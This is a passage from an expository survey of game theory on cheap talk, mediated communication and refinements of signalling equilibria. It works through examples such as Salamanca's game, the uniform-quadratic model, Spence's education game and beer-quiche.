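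The receiver's expected loss is 0.0300, compared with 0.0308 from one message. The gain is small because, when the state is above 0.2, the receiver gives up useful information with probability 4/9. The sender's expected loss falls by the same amount.

### Revealing and compromising

Aumann and Hart characterised everything that such conversations can achieve in two-person games where one side is better informed. Their theorem follows the conversation through three quantities: the receiver's current belief p, the list x of the sender's expected payoffs (one for each state), and the receiver's expected payoff β. The pair (x, β) is an equilibrium payoff of the game with long cheap talk exactly when some random process starts from the prior and that pair, and satisfies three conditions:

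- Today's values of p, x and β equal the average of tomorrow's.
- At each step, either p stays fixed or x stays fixed.
- The process settles at a belief and a pair of payoffs that form an equilibrium with no further talk.

The second condition describes two kinds of step. When the sender reveals something, the receiver's belief changes but the sender's expected payoffs cannot, because a sender who uses two messages in the same state must expect the same payoff from both. When the players use a lottery to choose between two continuations, the result changes the expected payoffs but not the receiver's belief, because it reveals nothing about the state. Aumann and Hart call a process of this kind a dimartingale.

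A game from Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, has both kinds of step. There are two equally likely states, and the sender can prove which one is true by showing a document. With a single message, the sender can get at most 2 in each state. In the longer conversation, the sender first gives a hint that is right three times in four. One hint leads the receiver to an action worth 3 to the sender in both states. After the other hint, the players toss a joint coin. On heads the receiver acts at once, which gives the sender 4 in the first state and 5 in the second. On tails the sender shows the document, which gives 2 and 1. The average after this hint is 3 in both states, so the sender is indifferent between the hints and can give them with the required probabilities. (Without documents, talk achieves nothing in this game, however long it lasts.)

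There may be no limit on how many steps are useful. Forges describes her 1990 example, in which a job candidate tells an employer about their taste for different tasks. Whatever the candidate's type, an open-ended conversation, which ends at a time nobody knows in advance, gives a much higher payoff than any with a fixed deadline.

Aumann and Hart's theorem concerns Nash equilibrium payoffs, so it does not require the receiver to respond sensibly to an unexpected message. This matters when the sender can show documents that prove the state. Forges and Koessler point out that their game has a Nash equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything the sender shows, although a receiver who actually saw proof of the state would not ignore it.

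### Communication equilibrium

The players could talk to a mediator instead of to each other. Roger Myerson formulated this idea in 1982, and in 1986 he and Forges each developed it for games with many stages. With one sender and one receiver, the mediator announces a rule q(a | ω), the probability of recommending action a when the sender reports state ω. The sender then privately reports a state to the mediator, who draws a recommendation according to the rule and gives it to the receiver. The receiver may ignore it.

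The rule is a communication equilibrium if honesty and obedience are optimal for the two players. Honesty requires that, for every true state ω and every false report ω′,

Σ_a q(a | ω) u_S(ω, a) ≥ Σ_a q(a | ω′) u_S(ω, a).

Obedience requires that, for every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

Σ_ω μ(ω) q(a | ω) u_R(ω, a) ≥ Σ_ω μ(ω) q(a | ω) u_R(ω, a′).

Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, define communication equilibrium for two players who both have private information and both act. In such an equilibrium, neither player can gain even by lying to the mediator and then disobeying its recommendation.

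These few inequalities cover every possible conversation because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any conversation, however long and with or without intermediaries, a mediator can ask the sender for the state, simulate the whole conversation in private, and tell the receiver only the resulting action. If the sender gained by lying to this mediator, the sender would also have gained in the original conversation by talking as if the state were different. The receiver learns less than in the original conversation, but the recommended action was optimal after every conversation that could have led to it, so it is still optimal on average. No conversation can therefore achieve more than the best mediator, although the argument needs more care for solution concepts that restrict off-path beliefs.

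Forges illustrates the difference a mediator makes with a game by Andrés Salamanca. The sender has the same preferences in both states.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's payoff, either state | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Receiver's payoff, state 1 (probability 0.4) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Receiver's payoff, state 2 (probability 0.6) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Without advice, the receiver takes action 2, the worst one for the sender. With one message, the sender can get an expected payoff of 2. The sender always says "state 1" in state 1, and says it with probability 2/3 in state 2, otherwise saying "state 2". The receiver responds to "state 2" with action 1. After hearing "state 1", the receiver considers both states equally likely and is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If the receiver then takes action 3 with probability 2/3, both messages give the sender the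 same expected payoff of 2. Further rounds of talk don't raise this payoff. Elliot Lipnowski and Doron Ravid proved that they never help a sender whose payoff does not depend on the state, although they may help the receiver.

A mediator can give the sender an expected payoff of 2.5. After a report of state 1, the mediator recommends action 3 with probability 3/4 and action 4 with probability 1/4. After a report of state 2, the mediator recommends action 1 or action 3 with equal probability. Either report gives the sender 2.5, so the sender gains nothing by lying. A receiver told to take action 1 or action 4 knows the state and wants to obey. A receiver told to take action 3 considers the two states equally likely, and no other action is better at those odds. The receiver's expected payoff is 4.1, compared with 3.6 without advice.

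### What a mediator adds when the bias is one-quarter

In the uniform-quadratic example with a bias of 1/4, a single message conveys nothing, and the receiver's loss is 0.0833. Goltsman and colleagues proved that the lowest loss a mediator can achieve is b(1 − b)/3 when the bias b is at most 1/2. For b = 1/4 this is 0.0625, a quarter less than with a single message.

Under their optimal rule for this bias, which Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura had proposed earlier, the mediator recommends 0.25 if the sender reports a state below 1/6. If the report is above 1/6, the mediator recommends 7/12 (about 0.583) with probability 9/10 and 0.25 otherwise.

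The deliberate errors make the sender honest. Without them, a receiver who heard "low" would choose 1/12, the midpoint of the low interval. A sender in state 1/6 wants 5/12, which is much closer to 7/12 than to 1/12, and so would report "high". When one high report in ten also produces the low recommendation, the average state behind that recommendation rises to 1/4. Since 1/4 and 7/12 are equally far from 5/12, the sender in state 1/6 is indifferent between the two reports. The errors make the receiver's choices less accurate, but without them the receiver would get no information. A mediator who only passed on or withheld reports would be useless, because the sender could do the same without help.

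Krishna and Morgan's two-stage conversations achieve part of this gain. For biases between 1/8 and 1/√8 (about 0.354), they use a more unusual conversation, which *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) describes. The sender first says whether the state is in the middle of the range or near one of the ends. If it is in the middle, the talk ends. Otherwise, a lottery decides whether the sender may say which end it is near. For b = 1/4, the indifference conditions hold when the middle runs from about 0.078 to 0.970 and the lottery stops the talk with probability about 0.54. The receiver's expected loss is then about 0.070.

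| Form of talk | Receiver's loss, b = 1/10 | Receiver's loss, b = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Best single message | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Krishna and Morgan's two stages | 0.0300 | about 0.070 |
| Best mediator | 0.0300 | 0.0625 |

For b = 1/10 the two-stage conversation already does as well as the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues proved that a conversation with a fixed number of rounds can do this whenever the bias is at most 1/8, and never when it is between 1/8 and 1/2. (From 1/2 upwards even a mediator achieves nothing.)

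The proof relies on the fact that a rule reaches the bound only if the sender in state 0 gets the ideal action, b, for certain. In a face-to-face conversation, the receiver must then choose b in all states from 0 to 2b and in no others. A sender just below 2b wants an action of almost 3b but gets b, which is too low by almost 2b. This sender could pretend to be in a higher state and get an action no higher than b + 1/2, the midpoint of the states above 2b. That is too high by about 1/2 − 2b, which is less than 2b when the bias exceeds 1/8, so the sender would pretend. The mediator avoids the problem by sometimes recommending b in high states as well.

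Chen and colleagues use PBE to study conversations in which one of the sender's two messages always ends the talk. For biases from 1/8 to 1/√8, the best such conversation with one more round always beats the best shorter one. Above 1/√8, none of these conversations conveys any information if it must end in finite time. More closely aligned players therefore don't always need more talk, since two rounds are enough for biases below 1/8 and no fixed number is best just above it.

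### Replacing the mediator

Such a mediator has to learn the sender's private information, which the sender may not like. Forges proved in 1985 that a much less intrusive helper is enough when there is one informed sender and one decision-maker. The helper gives each player a private instruction before they talk, without knowing or asking about the state, and the sender then sends a single message.

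In Salamanca's game, the sender needs only two words, "left" and "right". Half the time, the helper tells the sender to say "right" in both states and tells the receiver to answer "right" with action 3. The other half, the helper tells the sender to say "right" in state 1 and "left" in state 2, and tells the receiver to answer "right" with action 3 or action 4, with equal probability. The helper always tells the receiver to answer "left" with action 1. Each player sees only their own instruction. These instructions reproduce the mediator's probabilities exactly, and neither player gains by departing from them.

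Vida and Forges extended the result to two players who both have private information and both act. The players can still achieve essentially every communication equilibrium, but they may have to talk for a number of rounds that cannot be fixed in advance. A player who learns something useful first could stop cooperating, so the helper hides which round matters until that round is over. Forges found that with four or more players, plain conversation can replace the mediator without any helper.

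In some games, a single message can do as well as a mediator. In slides titled *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, Forges gives an example with a job candidate who is either creative or administrative. A mediator raises the candidate's average payoff from 3 to 4.25, and so does a single message that the candidate chooses partly at random. One message is enough because whenever two tasks are tied as best for the employer, they also give the candidate the same average payoff. Salamanca's game lacks this property because at even odds the receiver is indifferent between actions 2 and 3, which are worth 0 and 3 to the sender.

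### Repeated advice without feedback

*Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* studies a sender who observes a changing state and sends a message in every period, but never sees the receiver's action or the resulting payoff. The sender cannot reward or punish the receiver, but the receiver can count messages and set a quota for each one in every block of periods. Once the sender has used up a message's quota, the receiver treats any further use of it as a different message whose quota is not yet full.

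If the players repeat Salamanca's game many times, with a fresh state each time, the sender can say "state 1" in 80 per cent of periods, always when it is true and two times in three when it is not. The receiver answers "state 1" with action 3 and "state 2" with action 1, so the sender's average payoff is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. This would not work in a single period, because the sender would always say "state 1". Quotas fix the share of "state 1" messages at 80 per cent, so the sender gains nothing by shifting messages between states. The sender could also get 2.8 through commitment, and the paper proves that quotas let any sender whose payoff does not depend on the state reach the commitment payoff.

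That result depends on the solution concept. Aditya Kuvalekar, Elliot Lipnowski and João Ramos had studied the same problem in 2022 with independent states and PBE, and found that repetition does not help such a sender. Under PBE, the sender in the repeated version of Salamanca's game would still average at most 2. The newer paper uses uniform equilibrium, which requires only that sufficiently patient players cannot gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. A receiver who overrules a message because its quota is full may be choosing an action that is wrong given their beliefs. This happens in a small fraction of periods, near the end of each block, so the average loss is tiny. But PBE requires sequential rationality, which does not allow even one such choice. The credibility of quotas as a way to discipline an adviser depends on whether a receiver would follow them when they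 require a slightly bad decision.

### When competitors can share information

In all these games, the receiver has no private information. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, consider several players who each have private information about their own situation and each take an action. Their main application is to firms that compete on price and report to an intermediary, as landlords did with RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents. Every firm wants its rivals to charge more, so it is tempted to send whatever report would raise their prices.

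If the firms' private information is their costs, no mediator can convey any of it, whatever the distribution of costs. A high-cost firm wants to set a high price, but it earns little on each sale, so it gains less than a low-cost firm when rivals raise their prices. For firms to report their costs honestly, the mediator would have to recommend prices that their rivals would not want to follow.

If the firms' private information is about demand, these two interests align, because a firm facing strong demand both wants to charge a high price and gains more from high rival prices. A mediator can then convey information exactly when the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. Under one rule that works, when all the firms report low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so. A firm that reports low demand faces lower rival prices on average than if it had reported high demand,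 but only a low report can give it extra information about what its rivals will do. If the lowest possible demand is too close to the average, that information is not enough to make up for the lower rival prices, even for the firm that loses least from them.

Dai and Merotto show that simultaneous public announcements would convey no information in the demand case when equilibrium prices are above cost, because a firm hears its rivals' announcements whatever it says. But the mediator can make what a firm learns depend on what it reports. Their impossibility result for costs applies to reports that firms can falsify after learning the facts, so it does not apply to firms that agree beforehand to give an intermediary direct access to their records.

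## 1987 to 2025: choosing among many equilibria

In cheap talk, unrestricted off-path beliefs cause few problems, because the receiver can treat an unexpected message like an expected one. When messages directly reduce the sender's payoff, these beliefs can determine the outcome. Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain in *Signalling* how they increase the number of equilibria. PBE rules out empty threats, but the receiver can still assume the worst about anyone who sends an unexpected message and respond accordingly. The sender then avoids that message, so the receiver never sees evidence against the assumption.

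Signalling games are games with costly messages. A refinement is an extra condition that discards some equilibria as implausible. According to Wolitzky's *Lecture 3* (2024), the first systematic refinements for signalling games appeared in 1987, in one paper by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps and another by Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel.

### Education as a costly message

The standard signalling game is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. A worker knows their own productivity and chooses how much education to get. Employers see the education but not the productivity, and competition makes them pay a wage equal to the productivity they expect. Education does not make anyone more productive in this model, but it costs productive workers less.

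*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) uses a version with two types of worker, low with productivity 1 and high with productivity 2. Education level m costs a low worker m and a high worker m/2, and a worker's payoff is the wage minus this cost.

In one PBE, low workers get no education and high workers get one unit. Employers pay 2 to anyone with one unit and 1 to anyone with less. A low worker who imitated a high worker would spend 1 to raise the wage by 1, and so would gain nothing. The payoffs are 1 for low workers and 1.5 for high workers.

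Employers could just as well believe that anyone with less than 1.7 units of education is a low worker. High workers would then choose 1.7 units for a payoff of 1.15, which is better than the 1 they would get without education. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units gives a PBE. There are also equilibria in which everybody chooses the same amount of education. If 10 per cent of workers are low, the average productivity is 1.9, and the shared amount can be anything from 0 to 0.9, as long as employers assume that anyone who chooses a different amount is a low worker.

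### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps illustrated the problem with a smaller game in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987). The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to challenge the sender to a duel. The receiver wants to fight only a weak sender, so a duel is optimal only if the probability that the sender is weak is at least one half.

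The sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast (beer for the strong type, quiche for the weak type) and 2 for avoiding a duel.

| Sender | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (0.9) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak (0.1) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The two types cannot choose different breakfasts in equilibrium. A weak sender would then have to fight and would get at most 1, but could get at least 2 by copying the strong sender's breakfast. That leaves two equilibrium outcomes:

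- Everybody has beer. The receiver learns nothing from it and does not duel, but would duel with anyone who had quiche. Strong senders get 3. Weak senders get 2, and would get 1 from quiche.
- Everybody has quiche. The receiver does not duel, but would duel with anyone who had beer. Strong senders get 2, and would get 1 from beer. Weak senders get 3.

The quiche outcome depends on a strange belief. Nine in ten senders are strong, and only strong senders like beer, yet a receiver who sees a sender drinking beer must believe that the sender is at least as likely to be weak as strong. PBE allows this belief because nobody drinks beer in that equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium allows it too, because in signalling games of this simple form every PBE is also a sequential equilibrium.

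### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps's best-known refinement, the intuitive criterion, rules out beliefs of this kind. Take a PBE, and let u*(ω) be the sender's payoff from it in state ω. For any unused message m, the test has two steps:

1. Find the states in which the sender could possibly benefit from m. These are the states where u_S(ω, m, a) is at least u*(ω) for some action a that is optimal for the receiver under some belief.
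2. Suppose that the receiver's belief after m puts all its weight on those states. If there is a state in which the sender would then get more than u*(ω) from every action that could be optimal for the receiver, the equilibrium fails.

In the equilibrium with quiche, the unused message is beer. A weak sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from beer, so step 1 excludes the weak type. A strong sender gets 2 and could get 3 from beer. In step 2, the receiver is certain that a beer drinker is strong and does not duel. A strong sender then gets 3 by switching to beer, so the equilibrium fails.

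In the equilibrium where both types of sender have beer, the unused message is quiche. A strong sender already gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, and cannot gain by switching. A weak sender gets 2 and could get 3 by switching if the receiver did not duel. The receiver should therefore conclude that anyone who has quiche is weak, and duel. A weak sender who switched would then get only 1, so neither type switches and the equilibrium passes the test.

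Cho and Kreps motivated the criterion with a speech that the sender might make along with the unexpected message. A strong sender drinking the beer could point out that a weak one would have had no reason to order it. Kreps and Sobel report a more formal justification, which is that in almost all finite signalling games, an equilibrium that fails the criterion is not strategically stable. Strategic stability is a demanding condition from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens (1986) that roughly requires an outcome to survive every way of adding small mistakes to the players' strategies.

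In the education game with two types, the criterion leaves only one outcome. A low worker would never get more than one unit of education, even for a wage of 2, so employers must treat anyone with more than one unit as a high worker. High workers then have no reason to get 1.7 units when slightly more than one is enough.

The equilibria in which everybody gets the same education also fail. Suppose that 10 per cent of workers are low and nobody gets any education, so everybody earns 1.9. Getting 0.15 units would leave a low worker with at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than 1.9, but could leave a high worker with 2 − 0.075 = 1.925, which is more. Employers should therefore treat a worker with 0.15 units as high and pay 2, so high workers deviate. In the only outcome that passes, high workers get exactly one unit and low workers get none.

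### D1 and divinity

With three or more types, the intuitive criterion is often too weak to select a single outcome. Suppose workers' productivities are 1, 2 and 3. The criterion excludes the low worker at a given amount of education only if that amount would be unattractive to that worker even at a wage of 3. A medium worker who chooses that amount can count on a wage of only 2, which may not cover the cost of the education.

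D1, a stricter refinement, compares types with each other. The receiver must give a type zero probability if some other type would strictly gain from every response that would make the first type willing to deviate. Banks and Sobel proposed divinity, a weaker refinement that only requires the receiver to give such a type less weight than the prior does.

In the education game, any wage that would persuade a less productive worker to get extra education would appeal even more to a more productive one, who finds education easier. Under D1, employers therefore attribute extra education to the most productive worker who might want it. Cho and Kreps showed that, for any number of types, D1 selects the equilibrium in which the types separate fully with the least education. Eső and Schummer (2009), in *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria*, reach the same outcome from a different principle.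 They reject an equilibrium if exactly one set of types would gain from a deviation whatever the receiver believed about the relative likelihood of the types in that set.

### The Stiglitz critique

When 10 per cent of workers are low, the outcome that the intuitive criterion selects is worse for everybody than an equilibrium it rejects. Low workers get 1 and high workers get 1.5, although all of them would get 1.9 if nobody got any education. If only one worker in a thousand were low, high workers would still spend 0.5 on education to avoid a wage cut of 0.001. But if there were no low workers, nobody would get any education. Kreps and Sobel call this perhaps the least appealing aspect of these results. Their example is a used-car market where 99 per cent of the cars are good, but the owners of good cars still have to offer long warranties.

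Joseph Stiglitz objected that the criterion's reasoning stops too early, an objection Cho and Kreps discussed in their paper. Suppose employers conclude that anyone with 0.15 units of education is a high worker. All high workers then get 0.15 units, so employers should conclude that anyone with no education is low, and pay that person 1. But low workers would then do better by getting 0.15 units too, which leaves them with 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Employers who foresee this will expect both types to choose 0.15 units, and will pay only 1.9. High workers who deviate then get 1.9 − 0.075 = 1.825, less than the original 1.9, so they have no reason to deviate.

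On this view, the mistake is to reinterpret an unexpected message without also reinterpreting the usual one. This is not a mistake in every game. In the beer-quiche game, suppose strong senders switch from quiche to beer. Quiche now identifies weak senders, who would have to fight and would get 1, so they switch to beer too. Nine in ten senders are strong, so when all of them choose beer, the receiver does not duel. Strong senders get 3 instead of 2, so they still gain from deviating after everybody has adjusted.

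Some game theorists have responded with refinements that allow for the adjustment. George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite (1993) proposed that an unexpected message should make the receiver consider another equilibrium in which senders use it. If every type that uses the message in that equilibrium does at least as well as in the current one, and some type does better, the other equilibrium defeats the current one. When 10 per cent of workers are the low type, an equilibrium in which everybody gets a tiny amount of education defeats the one with full separation. In the beer-quiche game, neither equilibrium defeats the other, because weak senders prefer quiche and strong senders prefer beer.

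An earlier test by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry can instead reject every equilibrium, as it does in the education game with few low-ability workers. It rejects an equilibrium if some group of types, and no others, would gain from deviating when the receiver believes the deviation came from that group. In *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test*, Cai, Riley and Ye (2006) propose a condition of intermediate strength that considers deviations only by groups of similar types. They say it avoids selecting separating equilibria where they make no sense.

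Other theorists change the game so that the receiver's beliefs no longer need a special rule. If the receiver observes messages with some noise, every observation has positive probability and Bayes' rule always applies. Wolitzky also presents a model by Tommaso Denti (2021) in which observing the message lowers the receiver's payoff, perhaps only slightly. In the beer-quiche game, strong senders then always have beer.

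To see why, suppose that strong senders sometimes had quiche. They would do this only if beer made a duel more likely, and weak senders would then always have quiche. The receiver would not incur a cost to detect something that never happens, so the observations that lead to a duel must sometimes occur. But they would occur more often after beer, which only strong senders drink. Such an observation would therefore leave the probability that the sender is weak at 0.1 or less, and the receiver would not duel. As the cost of observing approaches zero, the probability that weak senders also have beer approaches 1, which is the outcome the intuitive criterion selects.

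Models of learning have produced conflicting results. Daniel Clark and Drew Fudenberg (2021) studied a large population in which long-lived senders experiment with messages and receivers learn what the messages mean. Stiglitz's objection does not apply to their model, because senders do send the unusual messages during the learning process. Their refinement is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game, and gives the same outcomes as D1 when all types value the receiver's actions in the same way, as workers value wages. But in an earlier model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson (1997), the long-run outcomes of the education game with two types always include the one that high workers prefer, and may not include full separation.

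### Messages that the sender can prove

Scepticism about an unusual choice can also help the receiver. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied senders who can prove what they know. Such a sender may stay silent but cannot lie.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each with equal probability, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If all sellers stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 2.5. Sellers of products with quality 3 or 4 would do better by proving it. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's product to have an average quality of 1.5, so sellers of products with quality 2 would prove it as well. Only sellers of products with quality 1 would gain nothing from proof, and buyers would pay 1 to anyone who stayed silent. Game theorists call this process unravelling. In the resulting PBE, buyers learn the quality of every product because they assume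 that a silent seller's product has quality 1.

Unravelling depends on several conditions:

- Proof must be cheap. If it costs 0.6, a seller with a quality of 2 gets 1.4 from proving it and 1.5 from staying silent along with sellers of quality 1, so the process stops there.
- Buyers must know that the seller has proof. If half of all sellers have none, whatever their quality, buyers cannot assume the worst about silence. In equilibrium they pay about 2.17 to a silent seller, and sellers who could prove a quality of 1 or 2 keep quiet.
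- Buyers must know which way the seller would like to mislead them. Here every seller wants to appear better, so there is one worst belief that discourages all of them from staying silent.

The same argument changes the outcome of Crawford and Sobel's model, where the sender always wants a higher action than the receiver does. Chen and colleagues consider a sender who can prove that the state is at least its true value. In state 1, the highest, the receiver's best action is higher than any action in a cheap-talk equilibrium, and the sender wants an even higher one. The sender therefore proves the state. The next-highest states then have the same reason to separate from those below them, and so on until the sender reveals every state.

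Senders can falsify most real messages, but at a cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost that increases with the size of the lie. In the equilibria he studies, the sender claims a higher state than the true one in almost every state. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so a sender who told the truth would seem to be in a lower state than the true one. Low states each have their own message, but high states share messages because the sender can exaggerate only up to a limit. The sender comes close to telling the truth in every state as the cost of lying becomes very high, and large groups of states share the same inflated claims as it approaches zero.

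### Why these refinements fail in cheap talk

If messages don't directly affect payoffs, the intuitive criterion and D1 don't eliminate any equilibrium outcome, because the receiver can interpret an unused message like one already in use. Kreps and Sobel point out that these refinements depend on signals affecting the payoffs of different types differently. In the beer-quiche game, the receiver can work out who might drink beer because strong and weak senders value it differently. The receiver can't interpret an unexpected message this way in cheap talk, where no type has a direct preference for one message over another.

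### New words with old meanings

Joseph Farrell introduced a different source of meaning in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). He assumed that the players already share a language such as English, so the receiver understands an unexpected sentence, which Farrell called a neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it.

Consider the sentence "the state is in J", where J is some set of states. Let a(J) be the receiver's best action if this is true and the receiver knows nothing else, and let u*(ω) again be the sender's equilibrium payoff. The sentence is credible if

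J = {ω : u_S(ω, a(J)) > u*(ω)}.

In other words, the sender would gain from being believed exactly when the state is in J. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if the sender has no credible neologism. *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018) reports an experiment in which people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

But some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. Farrell's example has two states, and the receiver has one action that is best in state 1, another that is best in state 2, and a third that is best under the prior. The table gives the sender's payoffs.

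| Receiver's action | Sender's payoff in state 1 | Sender's payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best for state 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best for state 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Best under the prior | 0 | 2 |

Honesty is not an equilibrium, because a sender in state 2 would get 0 by telling the truth and 1 by claiming to be in state 1. Babbling is the only equilibrium, and gives the sender 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. If the sender said "the state is 1" and the receiver believed it, the sender would get 2 instead of 0 in state 1, but 1 instead of 2 in state 2. The statement is credible because the sender gains from it only in state 1, so the only equilibrium fails.

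Stiglitz's objection applies here too. If the sender always used the new sentence in state 1, silence would reveal state 2. A sender in state 2 would then get 0 from silence and 1 from the new sentence, and so would prefer to use it. The receiver should therefore not believe the new sentence. Matthew Rabin (1990) proposed a stricter test of credibility that allows for imitators, and proved that every finite cheap-talk game has an equilibrium that passes it. But Chen and colleagues note that his test eliminates no equilibrium in the uniform-quadratic example.

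Farrell's test eliminates all of these equilibria whenever there are several. With a bias of 1/20, even the equilibrium with three intervals fails. In that equilibrium, a sender who says "high" gets an action of 0.733. Suppose the sender instead says that the state is above 0.756, and the receiver responds with 0.878, the midpoint of those states. In state 0.756, the sender wants 0.806, which is halfway between the two actions, and so is indifferent between them. The sender gains from the new claim in every higher state and in no lower one, so the claim is credible.

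### No incentive to separate

Chen and colleagues proposed a weaker condition that concerns only the lowest state. An equilibrium satisfies "no incentive to separate" if the sender in state 0 does at least as well as if the receiver knew the state. An equilibrium can fail this condition when state 0 shares a message with much higher states. The sender in state 0 usually wants to exaggerate, but the receiver's action is then too high even for this sender, who would rather reveal the state.

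In the uniform-quadratic example, the sender in state 0 wants an action of b. If the receiver knew the state, they would choose 0, which is too low by b. If the first interval has length ℓ, the equilibrium action is ℓ/2, which the sender likes at least as much as 0 when ℓ/2 ≤ 2b. The condition is therefore ℓ ≤ 4b. With b = 1/20, the first interval can be at most 0.2 long. Its length is 1 under babbling and 0.4 with two intervals, so both equilibria fail. With three intervals its length is 0.133, so that equilibrium passes.

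Only the finest partition survives because an equilibrium in this example fails exactly when a finer one exists. An equilibrium with N intervals has ℓ = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, which is greater than 4b exactly when 2N(N + 1)b is less than 1. This is also the condition for an equilibrium with N + 1 intervals to exist. In Crawford and Sobel's general model, Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with the largest number of intervals always passes. It is the only one that passes under the extra condition that makes the players' payoffs rise with the number of intervals.

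Chen and colleagues offer several reasons why the receiver should care about a sender in state 0. One applies when the sender can prove that the state is no higher than it really is. In state 0, this proof reveals the state exactly, and a sender who would gain by revealing it will use the proof. Equilibria that violate the condition therefore break down. The others survive because the receiver can assume that anyone who offers such a proof is in state 0.

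The condition also follows from small departures from pure cheap talk. Chen and colleagues consider two games. In the first, there is a small chance that the sender is always honest and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In the second, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. As these departures shrink to zero, any limit of the games' equilibria satisfies the condition, provided that senders in higher states never send lower messages and, in the second game, that the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. Without the restriction on senders, every equilibrium of the original game is a limit of equilibria of the first game, in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions.

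The condition gives a better reason to expect the finest partition than both players' preference for it before the sender learns the state. Its main limitation is that many cheap-talk games lack the lowest state it requires, one that senders in other states have little reason to imitate.

### Persuasive equilibria

Zeng's proposal applies to both costly and free messages. Like Mailath and his co-authors, he compares whole equilibria, but he also lets types change their minds as others leave. Suppose the players are in one equilibrium and consider another. The second is more persuasive if it uses some message that meets two conditions. At least one type that sends the message would strictly gain from the change, and any types that would lose from the change still follow, one after another, once the types before them have left.

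A version of the education game with three types of worker illustrates the argument. Their productivities are 1, 2 and 3, and each worker's cost of education is the amount of education divided by the worker's productivity. The table gives the workers' payoffs in three equilibria.

| Equilibrium | Low (35%) | Medium (20%) | High (45%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type gets a different amount of education | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
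| Nobody gets any education | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Medium and high workers get the same amount, about 1.69 | 1 | 1.85 | 2.13 |

D1 selects the equilibrium in the first row, although every worker would prefer the second. Zeng selects the third. High workers prefer it to the second because they get 2.13 instead of 2.1. Medium workers would rather get 2.1 without education, but once the high workers have left, employers pay only 1.36 to anyone without education. Medium workers then follow, because 1.85 is better than 1.36. The same unravelling makes sellers prove the quality of their products.

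In the game with two types, Zeng's rule selects whichever outcome high workers prefer. If at most half of the workers are low, nobody gets any education; otherwise, high workers separate. The outcome no longer jumps when the share of low workers falls to zero. In the beer-quiche game, the rule selects the equilibrium in which both types drink beer.

The rule also works in some cheap-talk games, because it does not require any message to be unexpected. In a game where the sender gets 3 in both states from honesty and 2 from babbling, it selects honesty, but it selects babbling if honesty gives only 1. It also allows babbling in Farrell's game above, where babbling is the only equilibrium. It does not single out the finest partition in Crawford and Sobel's model, and Zeng leaves open whether one criterion can select a unique outcome in both that model and Spence's.

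In some games, two equilibria are each more persuasive than the other. Zeng gives an example in which the sender and the receiver both want to coordinate but have no way to agree on which of two states a message stands for. He suggests that they may then settle for the least persuasive equilibrium, in which messages convey nothing.

### Renegotiation in repeated advice

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, apply a different test to a sender and a receiver who face a new decision in every period and eventually learn whether the sender told the truth. The threat of babbling forever after any lie can keep the sender completely honest, while the receiver takes full advantage of the truth. Babbling is always an equilibrium, so the threat is credible in the usual sense. But after a lie, both players would be better off forgiving it and starting again, and nothing prevents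 them from agreeing to do so.

Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require that no continuation of an equilibrium, including a punishment, be worse for both players than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin introduced this condition in 1989. Under it, the receiver cannot get close to the payoff from complete honesty and full use of the information. In the best equilibria that remain, the sender can still be truthful, but the receiver has to choose actions somewhat closer to what the sender wants. In the uniform-quadratic example, a larger bias lowers the receiver's best payoff, but that payoff stays above the babbling payoff however large the bias is.

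The condition restricts only how players punish each other over time. If they play only once, there is no later punishment to renegotiate, so every equilibrium, including babbling, satisfies the condition.

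## 1991 to 2025: what may be believed after an unexpected move

A receiver who applies the intuitive criterion considers who would gain from sending an unexpected message. But some beliefs after a surprise make no sense whatever the players' motives. They may contradict the other players' strategies, or treat a player's choice as evidence of something that player could not have known. Weak PBE allows such beliefs because it does not restrict beliefs off the equilibrium path. Economists often write that beliefs should follow Bayes' rule "whenever possible", but they have never agreed on what that phrase requires, and in some games the prediction depends on how it is interpreted.

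### Beliefs from small mistakes

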